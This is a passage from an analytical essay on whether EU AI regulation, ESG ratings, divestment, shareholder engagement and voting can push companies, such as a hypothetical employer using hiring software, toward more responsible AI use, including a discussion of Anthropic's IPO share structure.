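EthicsGrade had a similar view of the order of events. In 2023 Buckley, its AI ethicist, wrote that adopting digital ESG standards was "currently a commercial decision" but that enforced AI policy was "right around the corner". For hiring software, the wait for enforced policy has turned out to be more than four years.

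### The AI Act in late 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main change postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law's text, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. The table combines the law's dates with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, and on the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

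| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including social scoring and harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material | December 2026 |
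| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The rules already in force require some disclosure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of general-purpose models must publish summaries of the content they used for training. These summaries help an investor assess a company that builds such models, but they contain almost no information about how Brackwell uses its hiring tool.

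The EU has postponed the rules that would matter most for Brackwell until December 2027. Until then, an investor who asks for the Act's risk and quality records can expect to hear that nobody has to have them yet. The delay also removes, for now, the risk of a fine for breaching the high-risk duties, which can reach 3% of global turnover, or €60 million for a company with sales of €2 billion. Even a fund that ignores harm to applicants would take an interest in a fine of that size.

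The amended law also exempts many existing systems. If the seller of Brackwell's tool puts it on the EU market before the deadline and does not significantly change its design, the seller can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. An investor comparing two employers in 2028 might therefore find full documentation for a new tool and none for an older one, though the older tool could easily be worse. The exemption also gives the seller a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

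Even when the duties apply, they will produce less public information than Radclyffe hoped. Companies must keep detailed technical files for the authorities but don't have to publish them. Outsiders will mainly see a public database of high-risk systems. If a provider decides that a system within a listed high-risk use is exempt, it must still register the system there, but with less detail than the original Act required. This should at least expose some of the companies that Radclyffe expected to claim special circumstances.

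Common standards could make the remaining disclosures easier to compare, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems. It covers quality management, one of the two controls Radclyffe singled out in the draft.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has only delayed the duties. This helps Radclyffe's argument slightly, since the duties still stand and investors can ask companies now how they will meet them.

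### Sustainability reports and rating agencies

The EU has cut sustainability reporting much more deeply. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive originally covered all large companies, which could have as few as 250 employees, and many smaller listed ones. Amendments adopted in February 2026 limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The Commission's first proposal, which had no such turnover test, would already have removed about 80% of the companies covered.

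The companies that remain must still report on double materiality, including their effects on the world. A large employer such as Brackwell would probably stay in scope if it were based in the EU, but the firm that sells it hiring software might well drop out. Raters assessing such firms will have to go back to voluntary disclosure and questionnaires, which EthicsGrade struggled to get answered. The loss of information about AI is smaller than it sounds, because the reporting standards never had a separate chapter on AI. A company could describe its workforce policies at length and barely mention its hiring software.

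The EU has begun to require more of ESG rating agencies while requiring less of the companies they rate. Since July 2026, its regulation on ESG rating activities has required agencies to obtain authorisation or another form of approval to operate in the EU, disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest. They must also explain whether a rating measures risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. These disclosures address Radclyffe's complaint that raters hide their own values, and would make it harder for an investor to mistake a low-risk rating for a clean record on human rights. An agency that also helped companies answer ESG questionnaires, a business EthicsGrade later entered, would have to manage the resulting conflict of interest.

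Britain is following more slowly. The government has decided to bring ESG ratings under the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, and the new rules are due to start in June 2028.

Neither set of rules specifies what agencies must measure or requires the companies they rate to disclose more. An investor will be able to see that one agency judges Brackwell's hiring by its published policy and another by court cases. But neither agency will have Brackwell's rejection rates unless the company chooses to publish them or another law requires it to.

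## Whether investors can and do move companies on AI

If investors obtained Brackwell's rejection rates and did not like them, they could sell their shares, press the managers in private or vote against the directors. Economists have studied these options mostly in relation to climate change and traditional governance, where investors have been making demands for much longer than on AI.

### What selling the shares does

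When a fund sells its Brackwell shares, Brackwell loses no money, because another investor now owns them. The sale hurts only if the buyer wants a discount, since a lower share price means a higher cost of capital. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how much higher. They imagine that some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares and that everyone else has to absorb them. The extra return that dirty companies must then offer is roughly

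extra return ≈ m × d × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)

where m is the return investors normally require from shares on top of what safe assets pay, d is the dirty companies' share of the market's value, g is the fraction of investors' money that shuns them, and r is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen put m at 6%, d at 27%, g at 2% and r at 0.93:

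6% × 0.27 × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.004%

Shareholders who had required an 8% return from Brackwell would require about 8.004%, and a company worth £1 billion would lose roughly £500,000 in value. The effect is tiny because few investors take part and because clean and dirty shares mostly rise and fall together. An ordinary investor can therefore swap one for the other without much extra risk, and needs only a slightly higher return to do so.

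If a third of all money shunned the dirty companies, their required return would rise by about 0.11 percentage points under the formula. Raising Brackwell's required return from 8% to 9% would take about 82% of all money. In a later summary, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) likewise conclude that ethical investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also looked at how American companies' share prices changed when the companies joined or left an ethical index. Joining raised the price by about 0.25%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

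This weakens Radclyffe's claim about the cost of capital, but the formula covers only investors who avoid shares on principle. If investors in general expected Brackwell to lose lawsuits over its software, the share price could fall a long way even if none of them objected on ethical grounds. But if the software harms only the rejected applicants, selling the shares has almost no effect.

The best evidence on the other side is in BFI's *Climate Capitalists* (2024), a University of Chicago brief on research by Niels Joachim Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Simon Oh. They collected what managers told investors on conference calls about their companies' cost of capital. From 2016 to 2023, the greener half of the companies reported a cost of capital about one percentage point lower, on average, than the other half. Some big energy companies, including BP and Shell, began applying lower rates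 to their renewable divisions. Companies also promised larger emission cuts in sectors where the gap was wider.

One percentage point is more than two hundred times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. Part of the difference comes from how much money counts as ethical, since Gormsen, Huber and Oh put ESG funds at 25% of assets under management rather than 2%. But even with 25%, the formula gives only about 0.07%. A more likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Managers decide what to build using the cost of capital they believe they face, and they may believe that green companies can raise money more cheaply even if share prices barely show it. Among academics, 21% think green companies have a lower cost of capital, 23% think they don't and 55% are unsure.

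If belief is what counts, investors could influence Brackwell by convincing its board that lenders and shareholders care about hiring software. That is hard while rating agencies agree so little about which companies are well governed.

### How often private talks succeed

Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to keep their shares and use the rights that come with them. In *Active Ownership*, Karakaş (2015) describes a study with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large asset manager that did this. Between 1999 and 2009, the manager pursued 2,152 separate requests at 613 listed American companies. It succeeded 18% of the time, usually after two or three approaches, and the median successful request took a year.

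Governance requests succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 13% for environmental and social ones. Asking Brackwell to make a director responsible for its hiring software is a governance request and easy to grant, but asking it to fix or drop the software is a social request, so 13% is the better guide there. A fund that made that second request to fifty employers could expect six or seven to agree. It would succeed more often with companies that worried about their reputation, and when other investors supported it.

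Shares in companies that agreed to the manager's requests did 7.1% better than comparable shares over the following year, while refusals had no detectable effect on the price. Listening to investors may not explain the gain, because the manager chose which companies to approach and those that agreed may have been improving anyway.

An experiment described in *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) avoids that problem. Heeb and Kölbel worked with a provider of climate indexes to study 1,227 companies that had no science-based climate target. The provider's chief executive wrote to the board chairs of 300 randomly chosen companies to remind them that companies without a target would lose their place in the indexes. A year later, 21.0% of these companies had committed to a target, compared with 15.7% of those that got no letter. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*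 (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024), another version of the study, puts the difference at 6.4 percentage points within two years and finds that the letter cut companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years.

This is a remarkable effect for 300 letters, but I would treat the 18% with some caution. The letter produced only about 19 extra commitments, which can hardly explain the whole fall, so either many companies cut emissions without making the promise or the estimate is imprecise. The researchers found no effect on the companies' value, which suggests the boards were responding to a clear request and the embarrassment of exclusion rather than to a large financial penalty.

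Investors pressing companies on AI have no request as convenient as a science-based target, which is a standard climate commitment that outsiders check. They also have no standard measure of results like tonnes of carbon. The nearest equivalent for Brackwell would be its rejection rates by age and sex. Even with a standard target and measure, investors have found climate difficult. The idea that they would lead the move away from carbon has met "fundamental limits", according to *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026), a London School of Economics report.

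### Which investors ask about AI

*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, and on 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries, and most worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed companies. The researchers asked what investors could achieve and what help they would need, after finding that people who work on AI governance give investors "little focus". The study is good evidence that stewardship staff want to be involved, but weaker evidence about their employers, because most people who attend a roundtable on AI governance already care about it.

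Other evidence of investor interest is mixed. In late 2025, stewardship leaders at investors with $55 trillion in assets told EY that they wanted boards to explain how they oversee AI (*Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*). Of the 65 major investment managers in Sodali's *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI*, 26 had set explicit expectations and another 15 reported raising the subject with companies. But *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), by the campaign group Majority Action, found that none of the 25 largest American asset managers mentioned AI in their voting policies. It also cites a survey of 800 institutional investors in which 96% were investing in AI.

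Some American public pension funds do more. In 2025 the California State Teachers' Retirement System questioned executives at 18 companies about AI's effects on their workers, and Connecticut's funds have been asking companies how AI is changing jobs. These are mostly requests for information. The 25 largest public pension funds, like the asset managers, left AI out of their voting policies. The smaller funds of San Francisco and Vermont were the first to include it.

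Under San Francisco's policy, the fund may vote against directors when poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, but generally will not do so before then. If nobody sued, Brackwell's directors could therefore leave their software untested for years without losing the fund's vote.

Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, will consider voting against a director over "egregious social impact" combined with poor governance, whether or not shareholders lose money. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's oil fund, wants companies' AI systems independently verified and regularly audited. Majority Action attributes European investors' lead partly to the AI Act and to a broader legal view of what investors owe their clients. Railpen's *Navigating AI* (2026) gives investors a tool for comparing companies' AI governance, much as EthicsGrade did. Railpen tested the tool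 on its own shareholdings and found that companies were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it.

Radclyffe's former employer, Fidelity International, helps lead a coalition that has pressed the largest tech companies on ethical AI since 2022. In 2024 it began asking them to show how they apply their principles to particular products and how they assess the effects on human rights, which is close to the protocols Radclyffe wanted.

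### How shareholders vote

American shareholders voted on 18 proposals about AI in 2025. Majority Action reports that eight won more than 20% independent support and five won more than 30%. Independent support normally means the share of votes in favour, excluding votes by founders and other insiders. In a 2024 vote at Apple, 37.5% of votes cast backed a request for more openness about AI, according to Sustainable Investor. Sodali notes that no AI proposal has passed, but that AI proposals have attracted nearly double the support of comparable ESG proposals.

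The distinction between total and independent support matters most at companies with dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes than their stake would suggest. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, the public buys shares with one vote each, while Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of a second class with ten. Take a founder who owns 13 of every 100 shares, which is roughly Zuckerberg's position, all of them with ten votes:

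founder's votes: 13 × 10 = 130

everyone else's votes: 87 × 1 = 87

founder's share of the total: 130 ÷ 217 ≈ 60%

The other shareholders hold 40% of the votes, so if 40% of their votes went to a proposal on AI, it would have only 16% of the total. It would lose even if all of them voted for it.

Getting a proposal to a vote has also become harder. In February 2025 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, told companies that they would judge a proposal by its significance to the company and not just by its importance to society. This makes it easier for companies to exclude proposals about harms that fall on outsiders. In November 2025 the staff said that for the coming season they would stop giving a view on most requests to exclude proposals. Companies could largely rely on their own judgement, and an investor who disagreed might have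 to go to court.

Republican politicians have also attacked the proxy advisers, firms that advise investors how to vote. They say two of these firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, use their 90% share of the market to promote ESG. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to curb the advisers' influence, and the competition regulator was already investigating them. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced the advisers with their own AI systems, and Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season. Majority Action fears that an AI system trained on financial measures and past votes will overlook harms to society. That could happen, but AI might also help a small fund write and apply its own policy on AI, which it could not have afforded before.

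### Who controls Anthropic

Investors can vote on a shareholder proposal only if the company is listed. While a developer is private, its backers can bargain for rights when they invest, but a pension fund with no stake has no say. Some of the companies that build the most advanced models are now moving to public markets. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the same month, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that OpenAI was also taking steps to raise money from ordinary investors.

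Anthropic published its plans to list in October. It warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). These risks include the company's models developing too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and AI systems doing harm at scale without human intervention. The risk section is about 70,000 words long, compared with fewer than 16,000 when Meta listed (Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

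A long list of risks is weak evidence that a company is being candid, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read all of Anthropic's S-1 and thought the company was trying to sound like a normal company and "downplaying the danger quite a lot" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

The warnings did not put buyers off. When Anthropic began marketing the shares on 10 November, it expected to sell 825 million at between $70 and $78. Eight days later it priced 980 million at $83, raising the total to about $81 billion. Buyers might have paid more for a safer company, so the price doesn't show that they ignored the risks. But they had little reason to demand a discount for the worst risk, the one to humanity, because owning something else would not make them safer. An investor who expects a lawsuit against Brackwell, by contrast,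 can buy shares in its competitor.

The buyers also got very little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Public shareholders divide the other 49.9% of the votes, and Anthropic tells them they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. However, if most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public vote.

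Anthropic would say this protects its mission from investors who care only about profit. As a public benefit corporation, it is required by Delaware law to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects, an idea close to double materiality. Radclyffe's experience with financial technology start-ups suggests the worry about profit-driven investors is reasonable. But the same arrangement also shuts out investors who want the company to be more careful, and leaves everyone relying on the founders and trustees. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

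Investors could refuse to buy shares on such terms, but they rarely do. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one share class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors who refused to buy them would have missed those higher returns.

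### Pressure on companies that use AI

Most companies that use AI are more like Brackwell than Anthropic. If Brackwell has no controlling founder, a 30% vote against its chair is a serious embarrassment, so the chair will want to settle the matter before the meeting. The asset manager in Karakaş's study got its results in private talks, and the climate index provider only sent a letter. Counting only the proposals that pass therefore understates what investors achieve.

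In 2021 investors in Microsoft, whose shares carry one vote each, filed a proposal about its sales of technology to police and immigration authorities. They withdrew it before a vote when Microsoft agreed to commission an independent review of the effects on human rights.

Federated Hermes, an asset manager, concentrates on small and medium-sized companies that build AI into software for businesses and consumers. It says their managers are easier to reach, and that these companies decide which safeguards users get. The seller of Brackwell's hiring tool would also be a good target, because one change to the product would affect every employer that uses it. But many such sellers are private, so a fund would have to reach them through their customers.

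### Better disclosure and safer conduct

The AI Company Data Initiative, run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation with UNESCO, now gathers the kind of information that Fidelity's investment teams once asked Radclyffe for. The foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors and includes a checklist for investors to use in meetings. Only 40% of the companies report that their board or one of its committees oversees AI, according to Portfolio Adviser.

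The Investor Alliance for Human Rights explains that the findings are based on what companies publish. Like EthicsGrade's grades, they therefore do not prove that any company has tested its software, let alone fixed it.

Microsoft's review went further than a statement of principles because an outsider had to examine the products, but agreeing to a review is not the same as changing what the company sells. Amazon did change what it sold, though investors deserve little of the credit. In 2019 its shareholders rejected a proposal to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to governments. Amazon suspended police use of the software in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. By then, civil rights groups, researchers and some of its own employees had also campaigned against it.

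To find out whether pressure made Brackwell's hiring fairer, an investor could copy the climate experiment. A group of funds would write to a random half of the large employers that use such software, ask each for an independent bias test, and compare the two halves' rejection rates two years later. However, the employers they had not written to would have no particular reason to share their rates.
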